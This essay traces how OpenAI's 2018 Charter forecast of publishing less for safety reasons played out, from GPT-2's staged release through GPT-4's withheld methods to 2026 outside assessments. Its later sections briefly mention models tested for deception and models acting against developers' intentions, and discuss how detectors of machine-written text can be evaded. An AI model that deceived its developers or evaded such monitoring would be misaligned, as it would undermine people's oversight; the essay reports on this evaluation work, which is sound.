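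Brockman answered that evening that the count was a poor measure of OpenAI: "We don't encourage paper writing, and so paper acceptance isn't a measure we optimize." He guessed that, among those who did submit, OpenAI had the highest acceptance rate in the field. He was defending the laboratory's standing, not secrecy, since work can also come out as code or a blog post. Still, his answer contradicts what OpenAI had told researchers at its launch.

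An hour later Karpathy wrote to Musk again, arguing against openness. He said that progress in AI came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. Anyone could quickly rebuild a new algorithm from a published paper, but only a rich laboratory could run it at a scale that mattered. If OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and kept doing research in the open, he wrote, it "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google for free.

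In July 2017 Sutskever had already reported to Musk, as part of the fortnight's good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run obstacle courses. A researcher would take this as a compliment, but by Karpathy's argument OpenAI had helped its strongest competitor by publishing the algorithm.

Karpathy recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", not that it publish less. This suited both him and Musk, the email's recipient. A few hours later, Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". Sutskever and Brockman rejected the Tesla plan. Any replies they wrote to the point about openness are not in the compilation.

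Brockman and Sutskever had received a competitive case against open research by email about two months before Altman circulated the draft, yet the Charter attributes the expected decline in publishing to safety and security alone. OpenAI's public reasons therefore did not cover every consideration its leaders had in front of them, and readers in 2018 could not have known about the competitive one. OpenAI's leaders had also weighed openness by its usefulness to OpenAI before. In the January 2016 email about becoming less open, Sutskever called sharing everything the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes".

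The safety argument for publishing less was two years older than Karpathy's email, and Sutskever had made it privately to Musk and the others, when he had no public audience to impress. Karpathy no longer worked at OpenAI when he wrote his email. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that competition was the real reason and safety a pretext. In the compilation, none of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or Amodei proposes withholding research to beat Google, but the litigants released only a selection of emails, so the lack of such a proposal is weak evidence.

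The two motives are also harder to separate than they look. Musk feared that DeepMind's success would endanger the world, and Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. For people who believed this, keeping a useful algorithm from Google was a safety measure. Outsiders who did not believe it would have called this ordinary commercial secrecy. The Charter's phrase "safety and security concerns" is loose enough to cover such withholding.

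### The launch of OpenAI LP

The first round took longer than the four to six weeks Altman had hoped for. In December 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk answered nine days later that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

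On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP, which OpenAI had created under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had also raised a first round led by Hoffman and by Vinod Khosla's investment firm. According to the draft, OpenAI created the new structure because it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. The draft described a cap on the first investors' returns of 100 times their money, twice the multiple under discussion a year earlier. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they should never expect a profit. He also mentioned talks about a multi-billion-dollar investment, and Microsoft invested later in 2019.

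The Charter was central to the draft announcement, under which the company's primary duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Investors and employees had to sign papers accepting this duty, which was meant to "minimize conflicts of interest with the mission". The wording closely follows the Charter's sentence about substantial resources and conflicts of interest, but applies it openly to people with a financial stake. The draft also included the pledge to assist a rival, restated as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors then received nothing.

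OpenAI announced the new company on 11 March 2019. Musk asked only that OpenAI state explicitly that he had no financial interest in it. According to Fortune's review of the nonprofit's tax filing for that year, the nonprofit still described its goal as unconstrained by any need for a financial return.

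## What the publishing forecast predicts and the reasoning behind it

OpenAI forecast in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less and would make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. Checking this forecast against later events first requires deciding what its terms mean.

### The parts of the sentence

The baseline is "publishing most of our AI research", but OpenAI did not say how it measured "most". Counting papers, projects or working hours would give different figures, and outsiders cannot count undisclosed research.

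The Charter forecasts less publishing, which could mean fewer publications or a smaller share of the work. Suppose a laboratory finishes 50 projects in one year and publishes 40 of them, and some years later finishes 200 and publishes 60. It publishes more than before, but outsiders see 30 percent of its work instead of 80 percent. A falling share is the more natural reading, because "most" describes a share.

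OpenAI also gave safety and security as the reason it would publish less. This made the forecast harder to fulfil, because publishing less for some other reason would make it only partly right.

In the last part of the sentence, OpenAI predicts that sharing safety, policy and standards research will become more important, but not that it will share more of it. This fits with the first half, because if AI systems become so dangerous that a laboratory stops explaining how to build them, other laboratories have a greater need to know how to make theirs safe.

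OpenAI did not say when it would start publishing less, how much less it would publish, or how it would decide what to withhold. A reader in 2018 could not tell whether the decline would begin that year or in twenty years, or how dangerous a result would have to be before OpenAI kept it private.

### Safety and security

AI safety deals with harm that nobody intends. Clark described it to Congress as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable, and warned that unreliable systems could cause accidents. The race that OpenAI fears in the Charter is also a safety problem.

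Security deals with people who intend harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers deliberate attacks but not accidents or any "race to the bottom" between competitors. Security also covers theft. The paper notes that a successful attack on an AI system can give the attacker its algorithms and trained models.

These concerns are reasons to withhold different things. A fraudster with little skill gains most from a finished tool, so the fear of misuse is mainly a reason to withhold weights and easy-to-use software. A rival laboratory can build its own tools and gains most from a new idea, so the fear of a race is a reason not to publish the paper. Theft limits what secrecy can achieve in either case, since a determined thief can still steal unpublished weights from a badly protected server.

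### Opening early and closing late

People interested in AI safety had argued about openness since OpenAI's launch. In *Clopen AI*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) reported that they disagreed among themselves and listed the main contributions so far. One was *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which she called thorough. A journal published the paper in 2017.

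Bostrom began with the near term, where openness is fairly easy to defend. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so publishing it spreads the benefit at almost no cost. Laboratories already published so much that further openness would add only a small benefit. A more open laboratory would probably also speed up progress a little, and Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time.

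Bostrom expected the long-term effects to be worse. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front when somebody is about to build superintelligent AI. Suppose the finished system needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. A laboratory with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead cannot. The same problem arises if the controls make the system slower. In his example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and a developer in a close race could not use it without falling behind.

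Bostrom also answered OpenAI's 2015 argument that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw, so the AIs could all fail together.

To reconcile the near and long terms, Bostrom suggested that a project might "start out open and then switch to a closed development policy" later. If advanced AI is far away, anything a laboratory publishes now will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it does little to make the race closer. Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. The Charter does not cite Bostrom, but it also forecasts less publishing later and continued sharing of safety work.

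Bostrom himself identified the main weakness of this plan. One reason to want openness is that it commits a laboratory to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, but a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has made no such commitment. Someone must also recognise when to close, which is hard when nobody knows how far away AGI is.

### The case for withholding some work at once

Bostrom's argument gives a laboratory little reason to withhold anything while AGI is distant. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave a more immediate reason. The paper, which covered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, appeared in February 2018, seven weeks before the Charter, and followed a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI: Clark, Michael Page and Amodei.

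*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argued that AI makes attacks cheaper when they would otherwise require skilled human labour. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. Doing this by hand forces a choice between a few careful messages and many crude ones, but a program that writes careful messages automatically lets the criminal send many of them. Researchers who share every new capability by default make it available to such criminals too.

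Brundage and colleagues therefore asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings. They proposed studying arrangements such as risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas and licensing schemes that give users access through a central provider. In a post the same day, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), OpenAI mentioned sharing some safety and security research only among "a small set of trusted organizations" and said it had spent two years working on its internal policies.

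The authors noted that when AI researchers withheld results at the time, they usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to stop a rival from publishing first. They warned against using misuse as an excuse when "the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to state the reasons publicly. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI, so they had endorsed a standard by which outsiders could judge the laboratory's later secrecy. Three weeks before publication, Musk had forwarded Karpathy's competitive argument against open research to OpenAI's leaders.

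Clark applied the argument to a fairly narrow class of work, telling Congress that developers should "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". He was describing an exception to openness, whereas OpenAI had just forecast that it would publish less overall.

A laboratory that feared misuse would withhold particular tools and subjects straight away. If it feared racing, it would withhold its best methods on any subject, and more of them as AGI came closer. OpenAI's forecast is worded broadly enough to cover both patterns.

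### Whom publication helps: a text generator in 2019

Neither argument was enough to decide what a laboratory should do with a particular result. Researchers began working seriously on that problem after February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed weighing how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

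A laboratory in 2019 might have a program that writes plausible paragraphs, which people could use to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments or news. Shevlane and Dafoe would first ask whether these people would get the technology anyway. A government's propaganda agency might employ researchers who could build it unaided, so publication would help the agency little. But they advised considering everyone who might misuse the technology, most of whom have less talent and computing power. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since every laboratory could use it. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

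Attackers must also be able to use what a laboratory publishes. A seller of fake reviews could not rebuild the text generator from a paper but might manage to run the trained weights. Publication matters most to people skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the laboratory releases. An idea helps strong teams that had not thought of it, code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

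Two master's students at Brown University tested this by replicating GPT-2 and publishing their version, to show that partial publication was futile. Their success showed that people with their skills could work from what OpenAI had disclosed, though the seller of fake reviews could not. Their release is stronger evidence for their view, because a single release gives everyone else a working model.

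The same questions apply to defenders. Facebook and other large platforms would have to deal with much of the fake text, but they employ many AI researchers and might well have made the discovery themselves, so they would learn less from its publication. Publication would help defenders more if it drew new people into working on a defence, and if a good defence was possible.

The obvious defence is a program that detects machine-written text, and a generator can help train one. A team at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover partly for this purpose. But when the team discarded the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a free copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Even a good detector may cost too much to run everywhere, and a general warning that text may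 be fake could make people distrust true reports too.

On these factors, the laboratory has a reasonable case for withholding the weights for a time and a weaker case for withholding the paper. The weights would help many unskilled attackers, while the largest defenders could train a similar model themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". Their conclusion leaves out the other benefits of science, so a laboratory could accept it and still decide to publish.

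### The choices inside "publish or not"

The laboratory also has more than two options. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided a release into content, timing and distribution. The makers of the text generator could publish their paper immediately, give the weights to detection researchers, and release the weights to everyone six months later. Critics of "secrecy" and defenders of "caution" might both accept that plan.

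The Charter doesn't answer any of the four further questions that Whittlestone and Ovadya asked: when each type of release is appropriate, what process should govern the decision, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for all this.

They traced much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and what the field will need later. The last of these explains how someone could think a 2019 text generator nearly harmless and still favour withholding it, since laboratories may need practice at withholding work if much more dangerous systems are coming soon.

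They also observed that few researchers had ever published everything. Many left out the models, data or code that others would need to replicate their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. When OpenAI said it published "most" of its research, even the published research in the field was often incomplete.

### Objections to publishing less

Secrecy can make AI less safe by reducing outside scrutiny. Bostrom thought that developers could more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback on what it can do. Outsiders may correct that bias. Bostrom proposed letting them work on safety and telling them about the project's goals and plans, without publishing the methods that make the system powerful. The second half of the forecast also favors sharing safety research. This works well for a general safety technique,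 which others can try on their own systems, but badly for a claim that one unpublished model is safe, which outsiders cannot check without access to the model.

Another objection is that secrecy concentrates power. Krakovna wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judging the near-term dangers of proprietary AI to be "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open-source systems.

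Whittlestone and Ovadya replied that established procedures and institutions could reduce this danger by making publication decisions legitimate and preventing laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse not to publish. Biologists have specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk. AI had nothing comparable in 2018, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. The reply is sound in principle, but until such institutions exist, each laboratory decides for itself what to publish.

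Critics also argue that secrecy slows defence. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, justified the full release of a language model in 2019 by comparing it to security research, in which defenders need the same tools as attackers. Openness often does help in software security, because a programmer who learns of a flaw can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. But Shevlane and Dafoe described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no company can fix with an update. Socher's argument is therefore strongest where an easy defence exists, and a laboratory would have to check whether one does.

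### What researchers thought they should share

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers about publishing. The team emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at two leading conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey.

Each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and rated how openly researchers should share each one. A 5 meant "it must be shared every time", a 4 meant researchers needed a very strong reason not to share, and a 3 meant the field should encourage sharing. Each average below comes from 143 to 174 answers.

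| Part of the research | Average answer (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| General description of the method | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the method | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

The difference is larger in the share of people who chose the strictest answer, which was 84 percent for the general description of the method and 22 percent for the trained model. A laboratory that withheld its weights in 2019 would thus have broken a rule that few of its colleagues considered absolute, but nearly all of them would have objected if it had refused to explain its method even in outline.

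The survey also asked whether institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. The proposed review was a serious discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could lead to withholding parts of the work. 59 percent agreed and about a third disagreed. This is compatible with strong support for sharing, because the question about sharing did not mention any danger.

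The sample leans towards universities, where 80 percent of respondents worked, compared with 68 percent of the non-respondents Zhang and colleagues checked. It also includes only people who had published at these conferences, so it probably underrepresents people who were content to keep their work private.

### Four tests of the forecast

The simplest test of the forecast is whether OpenAI goes from publishing most of its research to publishing a clearly smaller share. Outsiders cannot see all of that research, but they can see whether OpenAI's important systems come with papers that would let others repeat the work. The forecast gives no date, so a slow start to the decline would not refute it. It would be wrong if OpenAI were still publishing most of its research when AGI was close, because the reasons for secrecy would then be strongest.

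The kind of detail OpenAI withholds gives some evidence of its motive. If it fears misuse, it should mainly withhold finished tools and work on dangerous subjects, and keep publishing harmless work. If it fears a race, it should withhold the methods that would most help a strong competitor. Ordinary commercial secrecy would hide those methods too, so their absence alone can't show whether the motive is fear of a race or commercial interest. But safety and security wouldn't explain hiding details that help neither attackers nor competitors, such as an unflattering test result.

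OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing less test the forecast more directly. If OpenAI cites competition, the forecast is wrong about the cause, even if it correctly predicted the decline. If OpenAI cites safety or security, its conduct should be consistent with that reason. For example, it should loosen a restriction meant to prevent misuse when the danger proves small, or when others have released something equivalent and secrecy no longer protects anyone.

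The last test is whether OpenAI shares more research on safety, policy and standards, judged by the number of papers and by whether they contain methods, tests and data that other laboratories can use. OpenAI predicted only that sharing this research would become more important, so a generous reader could accept a larger share of a shrinking total. The second half of the forecast would have failed if OpenAI also published less of this research and its share of the total did not rise.

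## What happened to OpenAI's publishing after 2018

OpenAI first cited the forecast ten months after making it, to explain why it was withholding most of its language model GPT-2. Its decisions about GPT-2 and its successors are evidence on three of the four tests: how much it publishes, what kind of detail it withholds and what reasons it gives. The fourth test is whether it shares more research on safety, policy and standards, and the evidence on that comes mostly from other work, much of it from 2026.

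### GPT-2 and staged release

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), posted on 14 February, GPT-2 could continue an opening coherently for a page or more, but even on a familiar subject such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable.

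OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a small version of the model, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It kept back the training data, the training code and the three larger versions. It worried that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter's forecast and described its decision as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns". Amodei, Clark and Sutskever were among the seven authors.

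OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. A laboratory worried about unskilled misuse would likewise publish the idea and restrict the finished tool. The restriction would have done little to slow a rival like Google.

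The rest of the release took nine months. In May OpenAI published the next size up and began sharing the two largest models with outside researchers. In August it published the third size. It then planned to release the largest within a few months, but said that misuse of the third model or a partner's findings could change that plan. It released the largest model in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, describes what OpenAI did in the meantime. Research groups at four institutions studied the larger models, either under a legal agreement or through a secure connection. OpenAI staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They saw some people discuss misusing GPT-2, but nobody seemed to be writing code to do it. The people discussing it showed little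 technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into unskilled people, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. OpenAI's monitoring could hardly detect the well-funded groups, which were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2. Its finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" therefore applied mainly to amateurs and small operators.

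Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, however, trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts, and it then wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, a rate OpenAI thought too low to rely on the detector alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human posts, it would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 genuine ones.

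Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from the GPT-2 models out of 10. The second-smallest model scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest. That was fair, but the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the model OpenAI had already released in August.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 nevertheless fits its stated reason for restricting the model. It said it feared misuse, looked for it, and lifted the restriction after finding little and after others had built similar models. By then it had announced OpenAI LP and had investors who might have preferred it to keep the model to sell. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, and Altman said in 2026 that the worry had been misplaced.

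### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API) (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives the model's continuation, so the customer never receives the weights. OpenAI had described the model and its training in a research paper, so the method was still largely public.

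OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could have used the weights. And an API let OpenAI cut off customers who misused the models, whereas it could not recall weights that people had copied.

The model's size is a poor reason for secrecy. Small businesses would want an API for a model too large to run themselves, but OpenAI could have offered one and released the weights as well. The size also weakens the argument from misuse a little, because a model that only large companies can run is not much use to the petty fraudsters OpenAI had worried about in 2019.

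The argument from misuse has better support. OpenAI reviewed every proposed application before it went live, and was most wary of those that let people generate large amounts of text with few limits. OpenAI (2024) later told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency consulting on open weights, that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Hackers with their own copies of the weights could have continued undetected. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its approach well to the agency, but controlling access does make misuse easier to detect and stop.

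OpenAI had to keep the weights private both to control misuse and to charge for access, so its conduct with GPT-3 doesn't show how much each motive mattered. OpenAI said it had both motives and listed making money first.

### GPT-4 and the end of the full paper

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing the method too. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's abilities at length, including a score in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10 percent. In one sentence, the report says it omits the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

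One of the charts shows how carefully OpenAI separated results from methods. Before training finished, it had predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next word in a collection of OpenAI's own code. It did this by fitting a curve to much smaller models,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the model's error, C is the computing used in training, a and b are fitted numbers, and c is the error that no amount of computing would remove. The smaller models had used up to 10,000 times less computing than GPT-4, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI argued that forecasts like this matter for safety, since a laboratory can prepare for abilities it sees coming. But the chart measures computing in units of GPT-4, so that GPT-4 itself used exactly 1. A reader can check the accuracy of the prediction without learning how much computing the model took.

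Other researchers had to guess how GPT-4 was built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. The paper estimates that a single network of the size it considers would have needed about 60 times as much training text as was available for GPT-3. It speculates that GPT-4 was instead closer to a "mixture of experts", a model in which only some parts work on any given input.

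The GPT-4 report was not traditional publishing in any ordinary sense, because nobody could have repeated the work from it. The decline that the Charter forecast had therefore reached OpenAI's most important model within five years, though only partly for the reason OpenAI had predicted. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was a more salient reason for the secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years.

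The items on the list fit his account. Knowing GPT-4's size, or how OpenAI assembled its training data, would help Google but would not help someone send phishing emails. A laboratory that feared a careless race might withhold the same details, so the list does not prove a commercial motive, but it is evidence against preventing misuse as the main one. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had asked laboratories to explain their secrecy in public and not to pass off commercial secrecy as caution. OpenAI did at least say that competition was one of its reasons.

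OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The plan was sensible and close to what Whittlestone and Ovadya had proposed in 2019, but it left OpenAI to choose the advisers and decide whether to take their advice.

### Open weights again in 2025

OpenAI still released some models' weights. In its 2024 comment to the government, it mentioned CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it released no language model's weights between the full GPT-2 and August 2025, when *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two reasoning models that anyone could download, use and modify under a permissive licence. OpenAI said the larger one came close to o4-mini, a recent paid model, on core reasoning tests.

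OpenAI's safety testing was far more thorough than in 2019. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first found that the larger model did not reach the "High" level of danger in its own risk framework for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, or AI that improves itself. OpenAI then acted as an attacker, using its own training tools to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology, chemistry and hacking, but the model still fell short of "High". Finally, OpenAI compared the altered model with open models that other developers had already released. On most of the biological tests, at least one of them came close to matching it.

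This is the right way to test an irreversible release, because a criminal would also alter the model before misusing it. The weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, and had its own Safety Advisory Group review them.

OpenAI thought it could release the models because of its safety testing, but competition is the more likely reason it wanted to. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman admitted in January that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, had reduced OpenAI's lead. Altman also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. VentureBeat also attributed the release to competition from open models that were nearly as good, starting with DeepSeek's R1. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want ChatGPT or its API.

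Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps". In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI had published its methods but withheld the finished models. By 2025 it had reversed this practice, giving away a finished model while withholding much of what a competitor would need to build the next one. Someone worried mainly about misuse would find the earlier practice safer.

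### What can be counted

OpenAI could disclose less about its best-known models without publishing less overall. No good annual count of its papers since 2018 exists, and one would be hard to compile. OpenAI puts much of its research on its own website, where papers are not always easy to distinguish from announcements, and a count of conference and journal papers would miss much of this work. Even a complete count would not be enough, because the Charter's baseline is a share of all OpenAI's research, including what it doesn't publish.

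The available counts are narrower in scope. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for every paper on safe AI development that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. These papers are good evidence that the companies were sharing technical safety work. But the count starts almost four years after the Charter, so it cannot show whether OpenAI was sharing more than before.

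Strauss and colleagues covered a longer period in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies, including OpenAI, and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the products, such as bias. If that is true of OpenAI, the second half of the forecast has come true for some kinds of safety research but not others. However, the finding pools several companies, and publications by the larger ones could dominate it.

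The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores each company's disclosures about its main model using 100 questions on topics such as training data, computing, risks and use. OpenAI scored 48 in October 2023, 49 in May 2024 and 35 in December 2025. The average for all companies also fell between the last two editions, from 58 to about 41. Some of the drop comes from changes to the index, whose compilers revised the questions for 2025 and assessed a different set of companies. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the information the index covers, somewhat less than the average company. The scores do not cover the years before 2023, when OpenAI published most.

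### Safety research and outside scrutiny

OpenAI has a better record of publishing on safety than on methods. It released GPT-4 with a long system card, which describes a model's dangers and the steps taken against them, and it has published cards for many later models. But it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying that this was not a frontier model. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outside organisations test early versions of its models. For GPT-5 the tests covered deception, hacking, laboratory planning in biology and the ability to work alone for long periods.

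These documents vary in depth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews them in detail, wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that 2026 model lacked many things Anthropic includes in its own. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

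OpenAI shared much more in the autumn of 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September) set out how the company would disclose cases of models acting against their developers' intentions, and came with six reports from the previous six months. A few days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, noted that one principle gave the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also issued guidance on what a good evaluation report should contain, such as the exact claim under test and the evidence that the result is valid. Other laboratories can use such guidance, and it is a fair example of the "standards research" in the Charter.

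On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors that study AI safety or the inner workings of models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

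Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is an example of how such an arrangement controls publication. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, without payment. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters because those models can be the most capable. In return, Transluce can report what access it requested but did not get, and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

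Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no log shows it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not that the system was off.

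Critics focused on these limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz considered the four groups credible and welcomed the programme, but saw it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Apollo's and Transluce's work will run into 2027, so as of December 2026 the programme is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of how much it has shared.

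Six days after naming the assessors, OpenAI disclosed its main internal measure of progress, which it had kept secret for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's perplexity figures and proposed that all laboratories use the measure to set shared safety limits.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first piece of the text, p₂ to the second and so on through N pieces, then

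log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code, where a perfect predictor would score zero. If the score uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the model's uncertainty at each step was about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

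In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that the figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model. Outsiders could not have known this. The early plateau suggests that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after the basic prediction stage. Mowshowitz also noted that the measure ignores this later training, and that scores depend on how each laboratory splits text into pieces, which makes it difficult to compare companies. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figures, because OpenAI calculated them on its private code.

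Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI had also weighed competition and safety when deciding what to publish about GPT-4, and both had favoured secrecy. This time the two conflicted, and OpenAI published the figures. It still gave away much less than it had withheld in 2023, because competitors can't use the figures to catch up, only to judge how far ahead OpenAI is.

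### Limits on what staff could publish

OpenAI has not treated all safety and policy research equally. Miles Brundage, first author on the 2018 paper on malicious uses, had led policy research at OpenAI and was advising it on its readiness for AGI when he left in October 2024. He explained in a public essay that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, so his complaint carries more weight than one from somebody who objected to publication review on principle.

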